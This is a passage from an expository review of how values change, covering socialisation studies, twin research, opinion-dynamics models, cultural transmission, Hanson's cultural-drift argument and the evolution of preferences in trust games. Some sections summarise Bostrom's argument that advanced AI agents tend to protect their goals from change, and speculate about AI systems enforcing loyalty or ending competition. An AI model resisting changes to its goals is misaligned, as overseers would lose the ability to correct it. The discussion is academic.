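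The study is most informative about settings that people choose. Children don't choose their parents and conscripts don't choose the army, so they have had no chance to find a setting that suits them, and there is more for socialisation to change. Attitudes may also change more easily than values. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which engineering students started out no more punitive towards criminals than social science students, but became more so during their degrees.

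### Why shared values don't prove influence

The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer influence from agreement between friends. Suppose half the people in a town care about animals, half don't, and nobody ever changes. If four out of five friendships are between people who agree, 80 per cent of the friends of people who care about animals will care about them too. An observer might conclude that concern for animals spreads between friends, though nobody has influenced anybody. Sociologists call the tendency to befriend similar people homophily.

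Friends also live through the same events. Bixter and Luhmann give the example of a fast-food restaurant that opens beside an office, after which many of the office workers gain weight. A bombing can likewise make a whole city care more about security. Neighbours then change in the same direction at the same time, even if they never speak to one another.

When one friend's values change before another's, that doesn't show that the first friend influenced the second. Suppose Ana and Ruth became friends because they are both soft-hearted and like the same books, and Ana gives up meat in March and Ruth in September. Ana may have influenced Ruth, or the temperament they share may have led each of them to vegetarianism separately. A survey could distinguish these explanations if it measured everything that drew them together, but none does. Gilman, Curran and colleagues (2014), in *Impulsive Social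 Influence Increases Impulsive Choices on a Temporal Discounting Task*, avoided the problem by deciding which peers' choices the participants would see. Their 51 young adults took the quick, small payment more often after seeing impulsive peers' choices than after seeing patient peers' choices.

Researchers can rarely assign people new companions for long enough to change their values, but *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with children. The researchers offered a random selection of German primary-school children a mentor for a year. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who spent an afternoon a week doing ordinary things with the child. The researchers measured prosociality, a child's willingness to help, share with and trust others, through games with real stakes and by asking the mothers. Children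 with a mentor became more prosocial than those without, and the difference remained two years later.

This is much better evidence of lasting influence than any agreement among friends, because chance decided which children got the offer. It still doesn't show that the children adopted their mentors' values. A mentor gives the child an example to copy, but also pays attention to her and takes her to new places, and a child who gets more kindness may become kinder whatever the mentor believes. The experiment also measured the effect of adding one person to a child's life, so we can't use it to work out what share of the child's values came from everyone else.

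### How much adults change at all

If adults' values hardly ever change, then saying that other people are the main cause of change explains little. Surveys can make change look more common than it is. Many people answer the same question differently two years later, but some of them misread it, were in a bad mood, or had no firm opinion either time.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, separated lasting change from this kind of noise using surveys that questioned the same Americans three times, two years apart. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of animal welfare at 3 and then at 6. If she has really changed, her third answer should be closer to 6 than to 3. If she has a settled opinion of about 4.5 and her answers vary around it, the third is as likely to be near 3 as near 6. Researchers can therefore check, across many people,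 whether the second answer predicts the third better than the first does.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. For most questions, people's answers fitted settled dispositions better than continual updating, and most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. If values are harder to change than attitudes, as Bardi and colleagues argue, lasting changes in adults' values should be rarer still.

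Bardi and Goodwin report a two-year study of the general population in Australia in which people who had gone through more life-changing events also changed their values more. Age had only a marginal effect. Marriage, a new job or a move abroad brings new people into someone's life, but also new duties and opportunities. The study measured how much people's lives had changed, so we can't tell from it which of these was responsible.

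### What twins can and can't show

Twin studies estimate how much of the difference between people's values comes from genes, shared upbringing and everything else. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some value, genes are a likely reason. Suppose identical twins' ratings of tradition correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Doubling the gap gives the share of the differences due to genes, 0.4. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to their shared upbringing. The other half of the differences comes from things that differ even between identical twins, such as separate friends, illnesses and careless answers.

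Keller, Bouchard and colleagues (1992), in *Work Values*, studied twins raised apart and estimated that genes account for about 40 per cent of the differences in what people want from a job. The rest came from environment and measurement error. The estimate is rough because the study included only a few dozen pairs. Other people's influence could explain much of the remainder, but the study does not show that it does.

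The balance between genetic and environmental influence may change with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, found that environments account for the differences in political attitudes among children and adolescents, and that the effect of the environment twins share grows during the teenage years. Among adults who had left home, genes had a substantial influence. So parents may shape a fifteen-year-old's political views, then lose some of that influence once she can choose her own company.

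These calculations assume that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect their values. If they do, the estimate of genetic influence will include some of the effects of upbringing. Genes may also act through other people. Someone with an inherited taste for novelty may seek out adventurous friends, who then make her more adventurous. Her identical twin will probably do the same, so the estimate of genetic influence will include the friends' influence too.

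### "Mostly" in childhood, in adulthood and between people

The causal part of the claim is most plausible for childhood. Children can't choose most of the people around them, they are still forming their values, and the mentoring experiment shows that one extra adult can make a difference that lasts for years. The twin research on political attitudes also suggests that the environment matters before people leave home. That environment includes money, neighbourhoods and schools as well as parents' beliefs, so "mostly because of other agents" is a reasonable guess about childhood if it covers everything others do to a child. The evidence doesn't settle whether children's values change mostly because they adopt other people's.

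The claim that values change mostly through interaction with other people lacks good support for adults. Lasting change seems to be uncommon, people often enter settings whose values they already share, and the clearest known trigger is a large change in circumstances. Other people are usually part of such a change, but nobody has separated the effect of their values from the effects of everything else that is new. The experiments on patience and risk show that adults can be influenced, but the measurements end too soon to show whether the change lasts.

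It is doubtful that interaction with others explains most of the differences between people's values. Genes account for a considerable part of these differences, and some of the similarity between companions exists before they meet. Friends, partners and colleagues could account for much of the rest, but so could private experience and measurement error, and twin studies put all of these in the same category.

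## How values spread through groups

A group's values can change a lot while every member stays consistent. Suppose Ruth, before she became a vegetarian, gave animal welfare an importance of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while her cousin Tom gave it 1. Neither had contradictory preferences, so a procedure for repairing inconsistencies would have left both of their values unchanged. But they ate together every week, and each moved a little towards the other's view.

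### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known model of this process in 1974. As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, everyone repeatedly replaces their view with a weighted average of their own view and their neighbours', and the weights never change. Say Ruth gives a weight of 0.8 to her own view and 0.2 to Tom's, while Tom gives 0.4 to Ruth's view and 0.6 to his own. After one meal, their views are

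Ruth: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Tom: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

After the second meal they are at 0.28 and 0.44, and after the third at 0.312 and 0.376. Each meal reduces the gap to two fifths of its previous size, and both converge on 1/3.

Tom covers two thirds of the distance between them because he listens to Ruth twice as much as she listens to him. They would meet at 2/3 if they swapped starting views and kept their weights, and at 1/2 if each gave the other a weight of 0.2. The outcome depends on where they start and how much each listens to the other, not on a flaw in either person's values.

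A person's social power is the weight of their starting view in the group's final view, which is 2/3 for Ruth and 1/3 for Tom. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), the psychologist John French devised an early version of the model in 1956, mainly to measure this power.

Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe a version in which each person has several numbers. Ruth could have one each for stew, fish and lentils, and average each with Tom's. Her preferences could never form a cycle, however much her ranking changed, because she would always have exactly one number for each dish. Copying the majority of her friends on each pair of dishes, by contrast, did give her a cycle.

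A group reaches a consensus if everyone gives some weight to their own view and at least one person's influence reaches everybody else, directly or through others. Two families that never meet will reach two separate agreements. Ruth and Ana could go on swapping rankings forever because each adopted the other's ranking every week and gave no weight to her own.

DeGroot designed his procedure for experts pooling probability estimates. Averaging makes sense there because individual errors can cancel out. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* proves that everyone in a large society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person approaches zero as the society grows. The theorem is harder to apply to values, since there may be no correct level of importance for Ruth and Tom to discover. A celebrity with a tenth of a society's social power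 can make its estimate of a fact less accurate, but her influence on its values may change what people care about without making them mistaken.

### Why people keep disagreeing

Averaging leads to consensus so easily that in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting division into two camps. Two camps with no contact would stay divided, but Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) point out in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* that social networks are usually densely connected, so most disagreements need another explanation.

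People may listen to each other less over time. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, give an example that we can apply to Ruth and Tom. Suppose Ruth ignores Tom, and from the second meal onwards Tom gives her view a weight of 1/t at meal t. Tom becomes harder to influence, but his view still converges on hers. If the weight is 1/t² instead, he never covers more than half of the gap left after the first meal, however many meals they share. So the finding that people become harder to influence as they grow up doesn't tell us whether they will end up agreeing, because that depends on how quickly their influence on each other declines.

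People may also stay attached to the view they started with. In the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed in the 1990s, each person's new view is

s × (weighted average of everyone's current views) + (1 − s) × (own starting view),

where s is the person's susceptibility to influence. With s = 1 this is DeGroot's model, and with s = 0 the person never changes. If Ruth and Tom keep their old weights and both have a susceptibility of 0.5, Ruth settles at 0.125 and Tom at 0.75. They have moved closer together, but they can go on talking forever without getting any closer.

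Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's in which four people start with opinions at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third listens to nobody. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model they settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, whereas in DeGroot's all four would end up at 75. People who never change have great power in both models. If Ruth gives equal weight to herself and two immovable friends, and has no attachment to her starting view, she ends up halfway between the friends wherever she began. A church or a television station that keeps repeating the same message can have the same effect as a person who never changes.

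In bounded-confidence models, people ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person repeatedly adopts the average of all views within a fixed distance, including their own. Suppose six friends start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each listens to anyone no more than 0.2 away. At first, a chain of listeners connects the whole group. But the people at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards first, and the two people in the middle eventually have more friends within reach on their outer side than on their inner side. This pulls them apart, and after five rounds they are at 0.38 and 0.62, too far apart to hear each other. The group has split into two camps of three, which settle at about 1/3 and 2/3.

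Hegselmann and Krause ran simulations of 625 simulated people whose starting views were random. When people listened only to views within 0.01 of their own, 38 different views survived. A limit of 0.15 produced two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. Once a gap wider than the limit opens between two neighbouring views, it never closes, because nobody on either side listens to anybody on the other.

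| Model | Whose views people average | Usual pattern | Ruth and Tom end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Their own and their neighbours' | Consensus | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | The same, plus their own starting view | Lasting disagreement | 0.125 and 0.75 |
| Bounded confidence | Only those close to their own | Clusters, or consensus if the limit is wide | 0 and 1 |

### Testing the models on real people

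Experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported the Friedkin-Johnsen model, according to Proskurnikov and Tempo. The evidence for bounded confidence is mixed. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who heard another opinion most often kept their own, sometimes compromised, and least often adopted the other one. Their choice depended on how confident the two people were, not on how far apart their opinions were. But in an experiment on redistributing wealth, people converged more with peers they felt close to, as bounded confidence would suggest.

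Another result in the review is hard to explain with any of the three models. Britons discussed immigration policy over Zoom, and those in politically like-minded groups came away with more extreme opinions. An average can't lie outside the range of its inputs, so in these models nobody can move beyond the group's most extreme starting view. A better explanation may be that people exchange arguments as well as positions. If Ruth's friends all lean towards vegetarianism for different reasons, each of them can leave dinner with new reasons and stronger convictions. Starnini and colleagues report an experiment in which exchanging arguments could explain polarisation even though nobody was reacting against an opponent.

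Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, checked whether such models can predict changes in whole populations. They tested four models, including Hegselmann and Krause's but not DeGroot's or Friedkin and Johnsen's. Their data came from the European Social Survey, which has questioned people about every two years since 2002. They chose six series in which answers had changed comparatively far, including religious belief in Portugal, attitudes to immigration in Britain and trust in other people in Hungary. They adjusted each model to fit the earlier rounds and then used it to predict each later round from the one before. The score was

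1 − (the model's error ÷ the error from predicting no change),

so a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than assuming everything stays the same scores 0.

All four models scored around 0, and none consistently beat the assumption of no change. The fitting procedure tended to produce settings at which the simulated people hardly influenced one another. The procedure works reasonably well, since it recovered the dynamics of three of the models from artificial data those models generated. The fourth model varies so much from run to run that in 72 per cent of cases it predicted its own artificial data worse than the assumption of no change did.

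This result counts against using these models to forecast values, but it doesn't show that people have no influence on one another. The models contain a fixed set of people who are affected only by conversation. In a real country, recessions and wars affect everyone at once, and people die, grow up and migrate. The survey also uses a new sample each time, so it can't show which individuals changed. Surveys that follow the same people can, but Starnini and colleagues note that these surveys usually don't record who talks to whom.

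The review also reports that the distribution of opinions in a country stays very stable, although individuals often change their answers. Kiley and Vaisey found that most such changes are temporary or measurement error, which would explain both facts. If they are right, a model of influence has little lasting change among adults to predict.

### What one number leaves out

Moor-Smith and Carpentras agree with critics that a single number can't adequately represent an opinion, and a value is even harder to represent this way. Tom may be at 1 because he thinks killing animals is wrong. If Ruth is at 1/3, she might eat meat less often, buy only free-range meat, or refuse to eat mammals. These are different standards, and none of them is a third of Tom's principle. Her number could also have risen because he told her how farmers keep pigs, which may have changed her beliefs but not her values.

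A number for one value also doesn't show what someone would give up for it. Students in Rokeach's experiments had to move other values down their rankings to move equality up, but Ruth's 0.2 can rise to 0.28 without lowering anything else she cares about. A model with one number per person can't represent how people's views on different issues are often connected. American surveys show that opinions on separate issues have become more closely aligned since the early 2000s, so someone's view on one is now a better guide to their view on another.

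These simplifications don't affect the logical point that a group's values can change without any member being inconsistent, but they limit what we can learn from the models about how often values change this way.

### Parents, peers and new generations

In the town from the first section, deaths and young people coming of age raised the number of vegetarians from 50 to 110. Suppose 30 surviving adults had also become vegetarians, bringing the number to 140. Generational replacement would account for 60 of the 90 extra vegetarians, and changes of mind for the other 30. Two surveys of the town would show only the total increase. To separate the two parts, researchers have to follow individuals, or at least compare people born in the same years.

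Replacement changes a population's values only if young people hold different values from the old people they replace, so its effect depends on where the young get their values. In a model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, parents first try to pass on their own value and succeed with probability d. If they fail, the child copies a random member of the whole population.

Suppose 20 per cent of adults are vegetarians, vegetarian parents succeed with probability 0.6, and meat-eating parents succeed with probability 0.2. A vegetarian's child becomes a vegetarian with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a meat-eater's child with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If both groups have equally large families, the share of vegetarians in the next generation is

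0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.264.

In general, the share of vegetarians, q, changes by q(1 − q) times the difference between the two groups' success rates. If the rates are equal, the share stays the same. Many children still end up with values their parents don't hold, but each group gains as many children as it loses. So social influence can change many people's values without changing how common each value is in the population.

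Bisin and Verdier also explain why the success rates might differ. They assume that parents judge a child's life by their own values, and that passing on a value takes effort. Vegetarian parents in a town of meat-eaters try hard because a child who copies the neighbours will probably eat meat. Meat-eating parents can rely on the neighbours. As vegetarians become more common, vegetarian parents try less hard and meat-eating parents try harder. In a simple version, each group's success rate is proportional to how much its parents mind a child adopting the other diet, multiplied by the other group's share of the population. If both groups mind equally, the town settles at half vegetarian. If vegetarians mind twice as much, it settles at two thirds.

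This gives another answer to Abelson's question. Different values can survive indefinitely even though every child is open to influence, but only if parents in the minority make more effort to pass theirs on. If parents made more effort when their value was already common, the majority's value would eventually take over.

The spread of a value also depends on how strongly people respond to its popularity. Suppose each person's chance of switching to a value is proportional to yᵃ, where y is the share of people who hold it. With a = 1, gains and losses cancel out, as they do when children copy people at random. With a = 2, people conform disproportionately to the majority, and a value held by 40 per cent shrinks because its gains, proportional to 0.6 × 0.4², are smaller than its losses, proportional to 0.4 × 0.6². With a below 1, the same minority grows. Starnini and colleagues report that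 experiments disagree about which case best describes how people behave. If people favour the majority, a harmful custom can last simply because it is common, as foot-binding did in China for centuries.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Values can also spread because the people who hold them have more children, conquer their neighbours or run more successful firms. But a value can spread for a while even if it reduces the number of children its holders have. Suppose the vegetarians in the last example have half as many children each as the meat-eaters. Only a ninth of the next generation then have vegetarian parents, but the share of vegetarians still rises from 20 to about 22 per cent, because vegetarian parents are better at passing on their values.

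Robin Hanson thinks something like this is happening to modern culture as a whole. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultures to species. He argues that the features that define a species improve faster through evolution when there are many small species, and that the shared features of a culture likewise improve when there are many cultures and the worse ones die out. According to Hanson, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one dominant culture among the world's elites, so selection has much less variety to work on. Selection is also weaker, because cultures hardly ever die when people are healthy, wealthy and at peace.

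Cultures have to cope with a quickly changing environment, in which the world economy doubles in less than twenty years. They also change quickly, because people admire activists who push for big cultural changes, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the changes are adaptive. Hanson concludes that culture is drifting in harmful directions. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* quotes him interpreting falling fertility as a sign that the world's main culture is becoming less adaptive.

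Hanson's argument needs more than the claim that people copy one another. Peasants copied one another just as much, but he argues that this did less damage because cultures that copied bad ideas tended to disappear. Low fertility is the main harmful trend he points to, and some critics say it is the only one he has identified. Its causes are also open to dispute. Birth rates can fall because people value children less, but they can also fall without any change in values, as when contraception improves or housing becomes expensive.

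Other critics object that adaptive values needn't be good. A culture might spread by conquering its neighbours or keeping women out of education, and we wouldn't want to imitate it. Hanson's defenders reply that he isn't treating adaptiveness as good in itself. He fears a long decline that would cause a lot of suffering and might wipe out values he cherishes, such as open inquiry. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his case depend on a forecast of decline as well as a theory of how cultures evolve.

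People may also be able to correct their culture's mistakes before it dies out. For example, a society that can develop vaccines doesn't need a plague to select for better customs. Correction works less well when a problem is hard to notice or damages a society's ability to notice it. Low fertility is easy to measure, but governments may not know how to raise it.

Another objection is that the changes have a direction, so "drift" is the wrong word. People may be choosing what benefits them but harms the group, as when each couple finds it easier to have fewer children. If so, more variety among cultures might not help much unless groups also competed harder or made their members bear more of the harm their choices cause.

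*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson describing how deeply he loved his culture and saying that, since learning about cultural drift, he sees his culture as broken and can't stay loyal to its key norms. By his own account, an argument changed his mind. This change is hard to explain as imitation of prestigious associates, though he may have stopped believing that his culture serves things he still values.

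### Will competition keep shaping values?

Hanson thinks selection has weakened. People who write about the long-term future disagree about whether it could stop altogether, especially if AI systems come to do most of the competing. The simplest reason to expect it to continue is that some values help their holders gain resources. For example, agents who value hard work will probably end up with more than agents who value leisure.

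But an agent with enough foresight can work hard now and enjoy its leisure later. If every agent did this, they would all compete in the same way whatever they ultimately wanted, so competition would no longer favour one set of values over another.

An agent has to make sure its successors still want what it wanted, which takes time, so agents who care less about this can expand faster. Suppose a careful family of agents doubles in number every generation and passes on its values perfectly. A careless family triples, but a tenth of its members lose the family's values each generation, so the number who keep them grows by a factor of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. After ten generations, each founder of the careful family has 1,024 descendants who share its values, and each founder of the careless one has about 20,600. If half of the careless family's members lost its values each generation, the factor would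 be only 1.5, and each founder would have about 58 such descendants. Competition therefore favours some loyalty to old values, but not necessarily perfect loyalty.

Those who think values will eventually become fixed reply that advanced AI systems could copy themselves exactly and inspect one another's goals, which would make perfect loyalty easy to secure. They add that a single government or AI system might become powerful enough to end competition altogether. But the societies that police their members' beliefs most strictly are not the most powerful today, which suggests that enforcing loyalty has drawbacks even when it succeeds. Competition could also continue within a dominant power, since departments and factions compete inside any large organisation, and one that suppressed all internal competition might decay.

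Even continued competition need not push every population towards the same values. How well a value does depends partly on what everyone else values, so several outcomes can be stable. For example, someone who keeps promises will prosper among people who reward honesty but lose money among people who cheat.

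## When dealing with other agents rewards having different values

If keeping promises is rewarded among honest people, someone who doesn't care about promises may have a reason to start caring before joining them. But an agent on its own usually has a reason to keep its values as they are, because, as Bagiński argued, it judges any change by its current values. For example, Ruth, a vegetarian, would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to animals, even though she would enjoy eating steak afterwards.

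The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity. He builds on Steve Omohundro's idea that advanced AI systems will have "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and not derived preferences such as Ruth's liking for a brand of soap. He thinks a software agent may have more reason to protect its goals than to survive, since it can leave behind an exact copy that pursues them.

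### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom also lists four reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is social signalling. Other agents may be able to perceive an agent's goals and use them to decide how to treat it. If nobody trusts it to keep a bargain, it may do better by coming to value keeping its word and letting others verify the change. Another reason is that others may care what its goals are. Suppose Ruth's vegetarian in-laws will leave their house only to someone who sincerely opposes eating animals, and they are good judges of sincerity. Even if Ruth only wants the house, she has a reason to start sincerely opposing eating animals.

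An agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as wanting to be someone who is moved by compassion. And it may drop a goal that takes more effort to store than it is worth. Suppose remembering a detailed ranking of cheeses takes Ruth 1 unit of effort, and she has a 1 per cent chance of ever facing a choice in which the ranking gains her 20 units. The ranking is worth only 0.2 units to her, less than the effort of remembering it, so she should forget it.

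An agent could change its goals because of storage costs even if it were alone, but signalling and social preferences require other agents. The wish to be compassionate might also depend on other agents, since Ruth could have picked it up from people she admires. Bostrom adds that some people may want to change their goals to make them less inconsistent, which is the motive that repair procedures assume. He doesn't estimate how often agents act on any of these reasons.

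### A loan between friends

Ana is thinking of lending Ruth money to stock a market stall. If she doesn't, each gets 1. If she does and Ruth shares the profits, each gets 2. But Ruth could keep everything, which would give her 3 and leave Ana with nothing. If Ruth cares only about money, she will keep everything. Ana foresees this and doesn't lend, so both get 1 when they could have had 2.

Now suppose that betraying Ana would make Ruth feel guilty, and that she dislikes the guilt as much as losing 1.5.

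| What happens | Ana's money | Ruth's money | Worth to Ruth, counting guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't lend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana lends, Ruth shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana lends, Ruth keeps everything | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Ruth now prefers to share. If Ana can see this, she lends, and Ruth earns 2 instead of 1. Guilt has the same effect whenever it would subtract more than 1 from the value of keeping everything, and Ruth never feels it because she doesn't betray anyone. Subtracting 0.5 would not be enough, since keeping everything would still be worth 2.5 to her.

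So even if Ruth cares only about money, she has a reason to become someone who would feel guilty. This is compatible with the argument for protecting one's goals, under which an agent should judge any change by its current goals. By Ruth's current goals, 2 is better than 1.

A contract could have the same effect. If a court would fine Ruth 1.5 for keeping the profits, Ana can safely lend to her, and Ruth's values needn't change. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, treat contracts as one solution to this kind of problem and the internalisation of norms as another. Guilt is more useful where courts are slow or expensive, or can't find out what happened.

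Ruth could also try to act as if she felt guilt. Discussing a different reason for becoming altruistic, Bostrom points out that an agent could get the same result by always choosing as if it had the new goal. But if Ruth cares only about money, she gains by dropping the act once she has Ana's money. Ana will lend only if she has reason to believe the act will continue.

### When nobody can see the guilt

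If Ana can't tell whether Ruth would feel guilty, she has to rely on how common honesty is among borrowers. Suppose a fraction q of them would feel guilty enough to share the profits. Lending earns Ana 2q on average and not lending earns her 1, so she lends if more than half of borrowers are honest. Ruth's own guilt doesn't affect that decision. It costs Ruth money if Ana lends, because she takes 2 instead of 3, and gains her nothing if Ana doesn't.

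Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, to study which values prosper when agents interact. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) explains, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines success, and success determines which preferences become more common. Preferences spread by selection in these models, so nobody has to change their mind. Guilt affects what people do, but only material rewards such as money count as success.

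In the model that Güth and colleagues use, a share p of lenders can tell honest borrowers from dishonest ones. When most borrowers are honest, the other lenders lend to everyone. An honest borrower then always earns 2. A dishonest one earns 1 from lenders who recognize her dishonesty and 3 from the rest, an average of 3 − 2p. Honest borrowers therefore earn more only if more than half of lenders can tell the difference.

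Detecting honesty may also cost a lender something, say 0.2 per decision. If 90 per cent of borrowers are honest, a lender who checks earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 = 1.7, while one who lends to everyone earns 1.8, so checking becomes rarer. Once fewer than half of lenders check, dishonest borrowers do better than honest ones, and honesty becomes rarer too. When only 70 per cent of borrowers are honest, checking earns 1.5 and lending to everyone earns 1.4, so checking spreads again. Both shares would stay constant if half of lenders checked and 80 per cent of borrowers were honest, but Güth and colleagues prove that a population that starts elsewhere will keep circling this point without settling.

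If nobody can detect honesty, it dies out. While most borrowers are honest, lenders lend, and dishonest borrowers earn 3 while honest ones earn 2. Once most borrowers are dishonest, lending stops and both types earn 1, but dishonest borrowers still gain more from an occasional loan made by mistake. Inaccurate detection also makes honesty harder to sustain. If lenders who check are right four times out of five, and most borrowers are honest, more than five sevenths of lenders must check before honest borrowers earn more than dishonest ones.

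The same is true of many other games. Economists including Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that when people meet at random and can't observe one another's preferences, a stable population behaves as if everyone cared only about material rewards. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) cites their paper among several confirming that how preferences evolve depends decisively on how well people can observe one another's preferences.

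*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends these results to games whose players come from separate groups, such as lenders and borrowers. Leaving aside outcomes in which people randomise, it proves that when preferences are almost always visible, an outcome can't be stable if another is better for everyone. This rules out a population in which nobody lends, because both sides do better when the lender lends and the borrower shares. When preferences are almost always hidden, an outcome can't be stable if someone could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. This rules out lending and sharing, because the borrower could earn more by keeping everything.

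But some traits can survive even when others can't see them. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* describes work by Frenkel, Heller and Teper showing that several biases can do so if each roughly compensates for the errors of the others. Honest people can also prosper without being recognized as honest if they mostly deal with one another, perhaps because they come from the same village. Two honest people who take turns as lender and borrower average 2 each, while two dishonest people can average at most 1.5.

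Free choice of partners doesn't guarantee that the most cooperative values win. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, people can see one another's preferences, and any two can leave their partners for each other if both would gain. Selfish people may lose out because they get stuck in wasteful arrangements, but people who want the largest joint payoff can lose out too.

The trust game rewards real guilt only as long as guilt is hard to fake. If Ruth could blush convincingly at will, she would get the loan, keep the profits and earn 3. The model in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* therefore lets the abilities to detect and fake preferences evolve along with the preferences themselves.

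### A machine that serves two people

Two people can also build an agent whose priorities change while their own stay the same. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people, companies or states that want a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that they can't improve for one of them without making it worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a machine must always choose the action that maximises

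w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the two people agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to everything the machine has since observed, and E₁ is the utility that person would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second person.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.4. If it rains, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so Alice has 2/3 and Bob has 1/3. If it rains again after the same forecasts, Alice's weight rises to 4/5. If it had stayed dry the first time, Bob would have had 3/4. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, but being right about the weather gives Alice more control over the machine's goals as well as its forecasts.

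They would agree to this because it works like a bet. In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

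A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because it divides the cake the same way whatever colour it sees. It halves the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives it all to the person with more weight if the weights are more unequal. With shifting weights, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the cake looks red and falls to 0.1 if it looks green, so the robot gives her the whole cake in the first case and none of it in the second, as both of them wanted.

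They both like the deal only because they disagree about the chance of red. Whatever the true chance is, their expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, compared with 40 if the robot halves the cake. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never shift, and the robot would maximise one weighted sum of their utilities, like the merged agent in Ngo's cake example. Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, but Bob would have little reason to help build it. Critch acknowledges that either person might misreport their beliefs or goals to get better terms.

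Alice and Bob chose the machine's whole policy at the start, including what it should do after each observation, and neither has changed their own goals, though an observer might think the machine's values had drifted towards Alice's. Critch shows that the machine acts like a single agent that is unsure whether Alice's beliefs and goals are the correct pair or Bob's are. He suggests that if a person's mind worked this way, the shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world. The machine's priorities change although it has no inconsistency to repair, but a single-agent model can still describe the change if it includes this unusual kind of uncertainty.

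### The gains from refining one's values

Critch's machine moves weight between goals that stay the same. The agents in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* work out more precisely what their goals imply. The single-agent theorem depends on the difference between an average and a maximum. Suppose Ruth gives dinner with Tom a value of 5, because it is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. If she thinks about it first, she can distinguish cooking together from going to a steakhouse, choose the one worth 8, and gain 3. She doesn't need to know in advance which she will prefer. As long as she expects their values to differ, the better one must be worth more on average than the mixture.

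Thinking takes time, so she should stop when another round would gain her less than the time it takes is worth. If successive rounds gain 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and the time for each is worth 1, she should stop after two, for a net gain of 2.5.

London and Mohseni also show that refinement can resolve a conflict between two of an agent's own values. Say Ruth thinks she must either be honest about a friend's cooking or be kind. If she finds a way of telling the truth that is kinder than lying, she doesn't have to decide how much honesty matters compared with kindness. The theorem guarantees only some chance of finding such an option, if one is possible.

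Two further theorems concern two agents. In one, they play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. One player splits an option into two versions, each with slightly different payoffs from the original. The changes to the two players' payoffs are independent, so the game usually stops being zero-sum. London and Mohseni conclude that both players should expect to gain. But in their proof, the player who didn't split an option has an expected gain of zero, to a first approximation, if play stays close to the old equilibrium. The conclusion that both gain depends on the players reaching the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The theorem also doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep them zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves.

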